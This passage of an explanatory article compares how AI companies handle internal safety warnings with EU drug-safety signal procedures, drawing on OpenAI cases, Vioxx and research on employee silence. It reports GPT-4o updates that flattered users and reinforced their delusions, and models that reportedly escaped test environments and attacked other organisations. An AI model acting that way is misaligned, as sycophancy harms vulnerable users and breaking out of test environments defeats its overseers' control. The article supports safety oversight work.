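# How AI companies handle internal safety warnings about deployed models

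## What counts as an internal safety warning, and who handles it

An internal safety warning is a message from someone inside an AI company that one of its models behaves in a way that could hurt people. Some warnings concern a model that the public already uses. Others concern an unreleased update to a live product, and these count too because the update would put existing customers at risk and the company can still hold it back. Whoever receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, whom to tell, and whether it justifies delaying or withdrawing something the company wants to sell. Much of the public evidence on these decisions concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI has described its procedures and partly because journalists have interviewed many of its staff. Other companies may work differently.

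### Concerns, signals, incidents and harms

In an invented case, an employee of a chatbot company is testing a new version that a small share of users already have and that the company plans to release to everyone in ten days. The employee writes as a person losing touch with reality might, saying that car number plates carry messages meant for him. The current version expresses doubt and suggests talking to someone he trusts, but the new version calls the pattern remarkable and offers to help decode it. The employee then finds three support emails from users of the new version whose conversations went the same way, and writes to a manager that the update seems to reinforce delusions.

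The behaviour has real precedents. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Fortune (2025) retold the story of one user with no history of mental illness who spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral before another company's chatbot helped him break free.

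The hypothetical employee has sent a concern, meaning a report that nobody has checked yet. It may be right, but it is based on one person's experiment and three emails.

Drug regulators call the next stage a signal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024) defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to be true "to justify verificatory action". A change in how often a known side effect occurs, or in whom, can qualify. For an AI product, a safety signal is information that suggests a new or changed risk and is strong enough to justify checking. In the invented case, the concern becomes a signal when someone on the safety team repeats the employee's comparison, gets the same result and decides that it deserves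 a proper test. The cause is still unknown at that point. EMA's *Signal management* notes that an illness or another medicine may explain what happened to a patient. Similarly, the three users may have held their beliefs before they opened the chatbot.

"Incident" has no agreed meaning in AI. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses the word only for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The wider definition is more useful inside a company, because staff can act on a near miss before anyone gets hurt. Under that definition, it is an incident if a user in the invented case stops taking his medication because the chatbot praised his insight, even if his sister persuades him to restart before he is harmed.

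A harm is confirmed when damage has occurred and adequate evidence ties it to the product. If the same user had ended up in hospital, the company would still need the chat log, the timing and his medical history before it could call the harm confirmed. The four terms describe how much is known, and a case can start at any of them. For example, a company may first hear of a danger from a lawsuit over a death, without any employee having raised a concern.

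The size of the harm also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new AI laws, defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. A chatbot that harms people one at a time could do a lot of damage without any single incident approaching either threshold. OpenAI also keeps an internal incident plan with a broader scope, and a warning like the invented employee's would fit more naturally there.

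### Where signals arise

OpenAI lists several ways in which it may learn of a possible incident, among them automated monitoring, user feedback, regulators, the press and employee escalation. Escalation means passing a concern or signal to someone with more authority to act on it. Inside a company the material for a signal tends to come from six places:

- Expert testers talk at length with each new version before launch. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes them as a way to catch what automated tests miss.
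- Automated classifiers, programs that sort conversations by content, run on a live product at a scale no human team could match. They find only what someone has built them to find. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.
- Abuse investigators look into suspicious accounts. OpenAI's were hunting for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group unable to keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.
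- Support mail can bring the first sign of something nobody was looking for. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded them and asked colleagues to investigate.
- Research on users can show patterns that no single conversation reveals. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes.
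- Staff try the models themselves, or hear about them at home. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked its model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance.

Warnings can also come from less obvious sources. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. These readers may see a troubling conversation that no classifier has flagged, but their job is to improve the model, and they may have no obvious way to report a concern about a user.

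Evidence of one problem can also come from two sources at once. The study of heavy users appeared online in March 2025, the same month as the emails to Altman. OpenAI began to connect the two only later, after more reports from users.

### How an update reaches users

A company can change a live chatbot many times without giving it a new name. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in the year after it joined ChatGPT in May 2024. Each began with further training. Engineers first show the model examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers often test many small changes separately before they merge them into one candidate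 update, so a fault may appear only in the combination.

| Stage | What happens | What a warning can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training change | Engineers adjust the examples or reward signals and produce a candidate | Engineers can rework or drop the change before any user meets it |
| Evaluations and expert testing | Staff run automated tests and talk with the candidate | The company can hold the candidate back or add a missing test |
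| A/B test | A small, random share of users gets the candidate, and staff compare their behaviour with that of other users | The company can end the trial while few people have the new version |
| Rollout | The company gives the new version to everyone, often over a day or more | The company can postpone or halt the release |
| After rollout | Staff watch feedback and usage | The company can change the model's instructions, restore the old version or correct the next one |

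Later remedies can be quick. In April 2025, after a GPT-4o update proved too eager to please, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions overnight and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. But by then the whole user base had been exposed. Earlier warnings are easier to act on but usually rest on thinner evidence, because few people have used the candidate model. The invented employee's case falls between the two. An A/B test is under way, so some users already have the new version, and the test is also measuring how much they like it.

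Whether a warning can stop a launch also depends on its subject. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users. It also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded but well-meaning user fits none of these categories. In the same account, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour or personality would block a launch until someone resolved them, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good.

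### The people who handle a warning

Companies seldom publish how they assess their staff, so outsiders have to infer what each role is rewarded for, mostly from the goals management sets.

Product teams decide what to build and when to release it, and their goals are the best documented. In early 2023 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Such engagement metrics track how much people use a product or how often they return. In October 2025 Turley circulated a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI argues that people return to a product because they find it useful. That is often true, but deluded users would also return to a chatbot that told them what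 they wanted to hear.

The model-behaviour team is responsible for a chatbot's tone and character. It succeeds when the chatbot is pleasant and follows the company's published rules of conduct. Much of the team's evidence is its members' trained judgement, which is hard to compare with usage figures.

Safety staff design tests, build safeguards and write the public reports that accompany major launches. Their job includes finding problems, but others set their schedule. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Investigators have a narrower task, and a team with a list of abuses to catch gets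 little credit for noticing a harm that isn't on it.

A company's lawyers work out whether it must report an incident to the authorities, and they defend it when someone sues. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. To limit liability, a legal team may push the company to remove a known danger or to minimize written discussion of it.

Executives make the final decision, and they are also responsible for revenue, competitiveness and meeting investors' expectations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026.) Directors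 are the least involved in the launch schedule, but they depend heavily on management for information.

This division between advising and deciding makes overrides possible. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a recorded safety recommendation not to. Dismissing a concern raised only in conversation doesn't count, because it leaves no recommendation on record for anyone to examine later.

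A warning about a routine update may never reach these senior bodies. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that senior leaders review the company's most advanced models and "other significant launches", and a change of personality may seem too small to count. It also names around ten kinds of team, from research to communications, that may take part in handling an incident. Once OpenAI has identified a risk, it records it in a register and assigns it an accountable owner. A concern that nobody has yet accepted as a risk has no such owner, and with so many teams involved, each can reasonably assume that another is handling it.

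### Four fates of a warning

After a company acts on a warning, someone has to check later whether the fix worked and whether the reason for it still holds. After Krueger's tests in 2020, OpenAI staff argued over whether Replika, an app offering chatbot companions, should keep using the company's technology. Some thought it was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content, though it is unclear from the public account how much Krueger's findings influenced either step. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults.

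A company may instead weigh a warning and reject it with reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* concerns a user later identified as the suspect in a shooting that left eight people dead. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not told the police because its rule required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The staff were worried about a user rather than a faulty model, but a company could reject a warning about a model in the same way. When a company states its reason, a reviewer can ask whether it applied its rule correctly, and whether a rule that requires an imminent threat suits a company that sees only one side of a person's life. The deaths alone do not prove that the decision was unreasonable given what the staff knew at the time.

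Companies reject other warnings without addressing their substance. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives in 2026 to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, which did not address whether the monitoring was adequate. The employees said that no new precautions followed, and OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. It is unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented this. Another reporting channel would have made no difference, since the warning had already reached people with the power to act. Requiring executives to answer the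 objection in writing, or giving a second person authority to stop the tests, could have helped.

Some warnings are lost before anyone decides what to do about them. The researchers who studied heavy ChatGPT users considered prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, MIT Media Lab's fuller copy of the New York Times investigation, reports that they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues found the study too small and loosely designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports of severe effects on users revived it. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but the published account mentions no decision to reject the idea and no one responsible for returning to it. Rules about who may overrule whom don't help when a suggestion never reaches a decision. Such a suggestion needs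 a named owner and a deadline for that person to answer.

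## How drug safety handles a signal, step by step

Trials before a medicine's approval usually follow a fairly small, selected group of patients for a limited time, so a rare or slow side effect may show up only once many more people take the drug. Companies and regulators therefore keep looking for harm after approval. This work is called pharmacovigilance. The World Health Organization's definition, which appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), covers detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing side effects and other problems with medicines.

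The European Union (EU) divides the handling of a signal into six steps. The main guide to them is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). EMA and national regulators share the early steps. The later ones belong to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), whose members include representatives of patients and health professionals. Companies run a similar process of their own for the medicines they sell. When a regulator finds the signal, the steps are these:

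| Step | Who acts | Question | Time allowed | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA or a national regulator | Does anything suggest a new or changed risk? | No fixed limit | The screening method, how often staff use it, and why |
| Validation | The regulator that found the signal | Does the evidence justify further analysis? | No fixed limit | A description of the signal in a shared EU tracking system |
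| Confirmation | PRAC's lead member for the medicine, or a national regulator | Does PRAC need to look at it? | 30 days from receipt | The decision, with reasons if the answer is no |
| Analysis and prioritisation | PRAC | How urgent is it, and does it need a full assessment? | By the end of the PRAC meeting | A timetable and a named lead assessor |
| Assessment | The lead assessor, then the whole of PRAC | Is there a new or changed risk? | Usually two months for the company to send data and 60 days for PRAC | An assessment report |
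| Recommendation | PRAC | What should the company or the regulators do? | EMA publishes it within a month of adoption | The action, any deadline and a short rationale |

### Finding and checking a signal

Most signals start with reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and companies. The EU collects these in its EudraVigilance database, which held more than 31 million reports on almost 18 million cases at the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Because nobody could read them all, software produces regular summaries for each active substance, and reviewers look for pairs of a medicine and an event that stand out. One common test is disproportionality, a statistical comparison that shows whether one kind of report is more common for one medicine than for others. Reviewers can dismiss a pair that the test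 flags and pursue one that it misses. EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that are often caused by medicines, and reviewers look closely at reports of these regardless of the statistics.

In validation, a reviewer considers what is already known about the risk, how strong the evidence is and how much the problem matters to patients. The reviewer checks whether the leaflet already mentions the side effect or an earlier review has dealt with it. If not, the reviewer removes duplicate reports and counts the cases that support a causal link. A case is more convincing if the timing fits, nothing else obviously explains the symptoms, and they went away when the patient stopped the drug. It is even more convincing if the symptoms came back when the patient restarted it. The reviewer also considers how many people take the medicine, since ten cases among a thousand patients is a much higher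 rate than ten among a million.

A signal that fails this check is labelled "non-validated", which means only that the evidence is too weak for now. One that passes goes to confirmation, where someone decides whether PRAC should see it. For medicines that the EU approves centrally, EMA usually validates the signal and PRAC's lead member for the product confirms it. For some nationally approved medicines, one regulator does both.

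Confirming a signal means deciding that PRAC should examine it, not that the medicine caused the harm. The reviewer can decline to confirm a signal if another procedure already covers the problem, if the leaflets of equivalent medicines already describe it, if little has changed since an earlier review of it, or if the evidence is too weak. The reasons for declining go to every PRAC member, and EMA shares them with companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) requires regulators to pay special attention to new signals about a medicine if they declined to confirm an earlier one.

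### Deciding what to do

PRAC sets priorities by the likely effect on patients. It considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people are taking the medicine and whether any of them are especially vulnerable. It also asks what would happen to patients who stopped the treatment, and whether they could switch to another. If a regulator thinks a problem can't wait for the next meeting, it can alert the EU network. Regulators can also act to protect patients before the assessment is complete.

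For a full assessment, PRAC appoints a lead assessor and usually asks the company to review all the relevant evidence it has, from trials to published case reports, and give its own conclusion. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains that requests normally go to the firm that first developed the medicine, because it probably has the most data. PRAC therefore depends partly on evidence from the company whose product is under review. The company may also comment on the assessor's draft. A single round takes about five months, with 30 days for confirmation, two months for the company and 60 days for PRAC. Some signals need more than one round.

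PRAC can conclude that routine monitoring is enough, or it can recommend a new warning in the product information, a letter to doctors, a further study or an inspection of the company. The most serious cases lead to a referral, which is a formal EU review of the medicine. For centrally approved medicines, another EMA committee must endorse any regulatory action PRAC recommends. OpenAI also separates advising from deciding, but EMA publishes PRAC's recommendations, so outsiders can see whether anyone departs from them.

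### The three-day rule and the qualified person

Some problems are too urgent for this timetable. A company has an "emerging safety issue" if it believes that a problem could have a major effect on patients or on the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks, and that regulators may need to act promptly. One example is an unexpectedly high death rate in a trial. The company should then write to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national regulators within three working days, describing the problem, the source of the information, and what it has done or plans to do. EMA asks companies not to use this route for less serious concerns, because too many notices would overwhelm the people who read them.

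The three days start when the company establishes that the problem meets the definition, so if a company spends months arguing over whether a problem is serious enough, the deadline may never begin to run. Regulators have some protection against this because companies must send individual reports of serious suspected side effects to EudraVigilance within 15 days, whatever they think the reports mean.

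EU law also requires every company that sells a medicine in the EU to name a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. This person must live and work in the EU, be permanently available to the company, and set up and maintain its safety monitoring system. EMA sends PRAC's requests for data to the qualified person, and in the week before each PRAC meeting it sends all qualified persons the lists of confirmed and non-confirmed signals. Because these messages go to a named person, a company can't easily claim that one got lost between departments. However, the qualified person has no legal veto over sales and is still the company's employee or contractor.

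Companies should keep an audit trail of each step, with dates, analyses, decisions and reasons. They must also arrange regular audits of the system, and since February 2026 the law has explicitly required auditors to have no direct involvement in the work they examine.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 regulation made companies responsible for more monitoring but less reporting. Previously, the law required companies to search EudraVigilance continuously and notify regulators at once of any signal they validated there. The EU applied this requirement only in a pilot, which began in February 2018 and covered a limited list of substances. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 notices under the pilot. They accepted 13 as valid, and one went to PRAC for evaluation.

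The Commission deleted the notification duty with effect from August 2025. All companies with medicines on the European market must now monitor EudraVigilance and use it together with their other data, but they use their own internal process to handle the signals they find. The three-day rule still applies to urgent problems. Companies must also apply to change the product information when a risk warrants it. Companies that submit periodic safety reports must include their validated signals, even the ones they later rejected.

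Guidance has changed more slowly than the law. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) gave the second quarter of 2026 as the date for an updated Module IX. In August 2026, the agency's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still listed revisions in response to the regulation as upcoming and gave no date for Module IX. Meanwhile, anyone using the 2017 text has to check it against the amended law.

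The pilot's results suggest that making companies forward every signal can create a lot of work for little gain. But EU regulators were already searching the same database, so there may have been little left for the companies to find. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence about an industry where only the company can see the data.

### How signals end

Most potential signals go no further than the first check. EMA reviewed 1,201 in 2025 and closed 894 (74%) without validating them. It kept another 99 under observation and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33, fewer than 3%, reached PRAC, which also received 27 from national regulators.

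Of those 60 signals, 26 led to changes in the product information and 12 led to only routine monitoring. One, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral. PRAC was still working on the other 21 at the end of the year. Two-thirds of the 39 signals it had decided led to a change in the product information.

Earlier reviews found a similar pattern. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 300 signals that PRAC assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. Product information changed in 101 cases, and PRAC closed 71 with no action beyond routine monitoring. Another 94 moved into other regulatory procedures, 20 led to other kinds of action, and 14 were unfinished or lacked a retrievable assessment. A larger review, covered in The Pharmaceutical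 Journal's *Medicine product information changed 228 times*, counted 453 investigations, just over half of which led to new product information.

Decision times vary widely. PRAC discussed 125 signals in its first 18 months and took a median of 30 days and a mean of 75 to reach a decision, according to *A description of signals during the first 18 months of the EMA* (2014). It decided 43% of them at the first meeting, while the slowest took 273 days. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported a median of five months from confirming a signal to recommending a way to reduce the risk, with the fastest taking five days. The medians differ partly because deciding that a signal needs no action can be quick, while agreeing on a new warning may take several rounds of evidence. Neither figure includes the time before a signal reached PRAC, when patients may already have been harmed.

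Insani and colleagues also looked for features that predicted a change in the product information. The odds of a change were about eight times as high when the evidence came from at least three kinds of source, such as case reports, clinical trials and laboratory work. They were about four times as high for serious events, for drugs no more than five years old, and for signals with a plausible suggested mechanism. The eightfold figure is very uncertain, since only 20 signals had that much support and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 40. Disproportionality made no detectable difference, perhaps because these signals had already passed earlier screening. Case reports were the only evidence for 43% of the signals that changed the product information, so a rule requiring several kinds of evidence would have missed many of them.

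A new warning may not make patients safer. Uppsala Reports' *Designing human-centred pharmacovigilance for real-world patient protection* (2026) points out that harm can continue after regulators have assessed a signal and chosen a remedy if doctors and patients can't use the information or nobody knows who is responsible for acting on it.

### Vioxx: a company discounts a signal

A company can hold strong evidence of harm and still explain it away, even in a closely regulated industry. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller made by Merck. Merck hoped Vioxx would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It tested this in the VIGOR trial, which gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*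 (Bombardier et al., 2000) reported about half as many serious stomach problems in the Vioxx group, but 0.4% of that group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck publicly favoured the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written privately in March 2000 that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there", according to emails the Wall Street Journal reported in 2004.

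Merck soon had evidence from trials that did compare Vioxx with a placebo, in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive problems. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, used documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what Merck knew. In April 2001 an internal analysis found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. In July Merck sent the FDA figures calculated by a different method, which focused on deaths during treatment. These showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, a much smaller gap.

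The FDA knew about the heart attacks in VIGOR, but the label carried no warning about them until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking it as among people taking a placebo.

These events took place mainly in the United States and before the current EU rules, so they don't show how well Module IX works. But they do show the weakness of a reporting deadline that starts only when the company itself concludes there is a safety issue. If Merck's managers had persuaded themselves that naproxen explained the results, they would have seen no emerging safety issue to report. Discounting a signal can be reasonable, since most potential signals come to nothing, but Merck was wrong to rely on a convenient explanation it had not adequately tested, especially when its internal analysis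 of deaths gave it strong reason to reconsider. A regulator with prompt access to that analysis could have challenged Merck's interpretation three years before the withdrawal.

### What AI companies could borrow

Several researchers have proposed adapting drug safety methods to AI. In *Algorithmovigilance* (2021), Embi coined the title term for monitoring the harmful effects of healthcare algorithms. Balendran and colleagues argued in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024) that some of the same ideas could be useful beyond healthcare. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that regulators oversee large general-purpose models throughout their lives, including after release, as the FDA does with medical products.

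A company could adopt much of the EU procedure without waiting for a regulator. The procedure is useful partly because it separates deciding whether something deserves a check from deciding whether the product caused harm. At OpenAI, an idea to prompt ChatGPT users to take breaks lapsed. Under the EU procedure, a reviewer who doubted the study behind the idea would have had to ask for more data or close the signal with a written reason. Either would have left a record for a colleague to return to when the reports of severe effects arrived.

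The invented employee's company has ten days until its launch. If it copied the EU's deadlines, the 30 days for confirmation alone would end almost three weeks after the launch. It could keep the steps but allow a day or two for each. A safety researcher might repeat the employee's conversations on both versions the next day. A colleague outside the product team could then decide whether the result needs a full investigation, and a named manager could answer before the launch date. The deadlines should run from when the employee sends the concern, so that nobody can delay them by debating how serious the problem is.

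Written reasons for closing a case would be just as useful. An AI company will probably close most of the warnings it examines, as EMA does, and often with good reason. Suppose the researcher in the invented case finds that the current version encourages delusions as often as the update does. The company might close the signal about the update but open another about the live product. If it recorded only "no difference between versions", the next person to receive a similar complaint might wrongly conclude that both versions were safe.

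### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's active substance stays the same for years, so evidence about it accumulates. The drugs that prompted signals in PRAC's first 18 months had been on the market for a median of 12 years. OpenAI, by contrast, updated GPT-4o so often that two newer versions could be out by the end of a five-month assessment. In *An FDA for AI?*, which considers whether governments should license advanced models as they license drugs, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the related objection that the regulated product is hard to define and that several parties may share responsibility for it. For example, one company may train a model while another builds it into an app with its own instructions and safeguards.

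Old evidence can still be useful. PRAC can extend a safety signal from one drug to others of the same class, and an AI company could similarly extend one from a single version to every version trained with the same reward signal. Unlike drug makers, AI companies can also keep an old version and give it exactly the same prompts as the new one, as often as they like, without putting a patient at risk. This makes it much easier to tell whether an update changed the model's behaviour, but not whether that behaviour harmed anyone.

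Harm from a chatbot is harder to trace than harm from a medicine because the records are worse. In the EU, a report of a suspected side effect must identify at least a reporter, a patient, a suspected reaction and a medicine, and regulators and companies use a common medical dictionary to classify the reaction. A chatbot user may not know which version they used, especially during an A/B test. The company's logs can show the version and the length of each conversation, but not whether the user later lost a job or went to hospital. A hospital may know that a patient had a breakdown but not that they had been using a chatbot. Unless someone links the company's records to the hospital's, nobody can tell how common the harm is among people who used a particular version.

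Even a complete record might leave the cause in doubt. People who are already unwell may spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use could be a symptom of their illness as well as a cause. Someone who recovers after they stop using it may also have started treatment or moved back in with family. Biology can sometimes settle whether a drug is the cause. Regulators rejected a signal linking two anti-inflammatory drugs, adalimumab and infliximab, to brain tumours partly because the molecules are probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain. Investigators have no comparable physical barrier to help them rule out a conversation's effect on someone's beliefs.

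The biggest difference is in outside access to the evidence. EU drug regulators search the reports of suspected side effects themselves, so they can find signals a company has missed or played down. They can also question the company's reasoning in its periodic reports and inspect its records. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own products. Some AI laws require them to report certain serious incidents, but regulators don't routinely re-examine the lesser signals a company decides to close. An AI company that adopted only the EU system's internal procedures would keep better records and make decisions faster, but its own managers would still judge whether its product was safe. To get some of the protection that drug regulators provide, it would need to give someone outside its management access to the original evidence, including evidence from closed cases.

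## Why warnings fail to reach or move decision-makers

Deadlines and written reasons help only if someone sends a warning and a person with authority takes it seriously. Organisational researchers have studied why warnings go unsent or aren't taken seriously for more than sixty years. Their subjects include nurses, software managers, NASA engineers and many students, but hardly anyone at an AI company. The findings therefore suggest where warnings might fail at an AI company, but not how often they do.

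### Employees keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that employees learn silence from one another, so a company can have a silent workforce without hiring unusually timid people. In their model, which the paper did not test, staff talk to and watch their colleagues until they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a summary for general readers, the same researchers cited a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

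For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time workers who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four of them (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Fifteen mentioned the poor performance of a colleague or boss, 14 mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness.

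Twelve of the 40 people feared being given a label such as "troublemaker", and 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on. Ten thought speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing a promotion, and eight didn't want to hurt someone else. Many gave more than one reason for staying silent.

The 85% figure is less striking given that the interviewees volunteered knowing the topic, and a single silent occasion was enough to count. About half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the percentage because they call for different remedies. A promise not to punish anyone might reassure the nine who feared punishment, but it wouldn't give the ten who expected no response a reason to speak up. They would need to see that an earlier warning had changed something, or had at least received a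 proper answer.

In the interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about a problem said that colleagues knew about it too and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who has heard no warnings therefore can't conclude that nobody has noticed a problem.

Some employees keep quiet because speaking up seems improper, even when they aren't particularly afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) investigated such unspoken rules in four studies. The first drew on transcripts of interviews with more than 230 employees at all levels of a multinational technology company, and found that people held back ideas for improvements as well as bad news (Amy Edmondson, *The importance of psychological safety*, HR Magazine). The later studies used surveys and found that other workers held the same beliefs, and that these beliefs helped to predict silence even after other explanations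 were taken into account.

The researchers measured five beliefs, and the invented employee who suspects that a chatbot update reinforces delusions could run into all of them:

- The boss identifies with the current plan and will take criticism of it personally. The employee's manager may have spent months on the update.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution. The employee has one experiment and three support emails.
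- Nobody should go over the boss's head. The safety team may be outside the employee's chain of command.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others. The next chance to speak may be a launch meeting with senior executives.
- Speaking up harms a career. The employee may be hoping for a promotion.

The belief that staff need solid data before raising a concern does the most damage to early warnings, which almost always rest on thin evidence. The belief is partly reasonable, since managers can't investigate every hunch. A company could still screen out hunches by telling staff how little evidence they need, such as one conversation with the model that someone else can reproduce.

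Most of this evidence is self-reported. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes research by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that added a laboratory experiment to two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They found that people who feel they have little power tend to withhold concerns. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, the effect was much weaker among people who thought their supervisor was open to input. Companies can work on this without changing the hierarchy, because managers can become more receptive.

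### Bad news gets milder on the way up

Even an employee who speaks up may leave out the worst part. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the "MUM effect", short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. In their experiment, each student learned that another volunteer, Glen, should phone home about some news, which was either good or bad. Students were less ready to tell Glen what kind of news it was when it was bad. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that the design ruled out other reasons for holding back, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. But Vaswani (2014) notes that all but one of the students conveyed the message once Glen had prompted them, so a direct question can recover information that a messenger would not volunteer.

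*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found the same reluctance with a different method. Students imagined glimpsing a close friend's exam result and then being asked about it by the friend. Among the 309 students included in the analysis, average reluctance to share the result was 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Reluctance was associated mainly with fear of upsetting the friend, and much less with fear of being blamed.

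A boss can do more harm to the messenger than a close friend can, but people may hesitate to pass on bad news even to someone they will never meet. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news. This difference appeared only when the message was important, and it did not appear in Madrid.

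Differences in rank probably make the problem worse. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down bad news to their superiors. This seemed most common among people who wanted promotion and did not trust their supervisor, although the evidence on this was inconsistent.

Small changes in wording add up when a warning passes through several layers of management. Suppose an employee writes that an update "seems to reinforce delusions". The employee's manager, who wants to be fair to the product team, tells a director that the new version may be too agreeable with vulnerable users. The director mentions "some feedback on tone" to the executive who will approve the launch. None of them has lied, but the executive has no reason to delay the launch. If each of three people had an 80% chance of passing on the word "delusions", it would reach the executive only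 about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The simplest protection is to attach the original report and its supporting conversations to every summary.

### A manager hears and carries on

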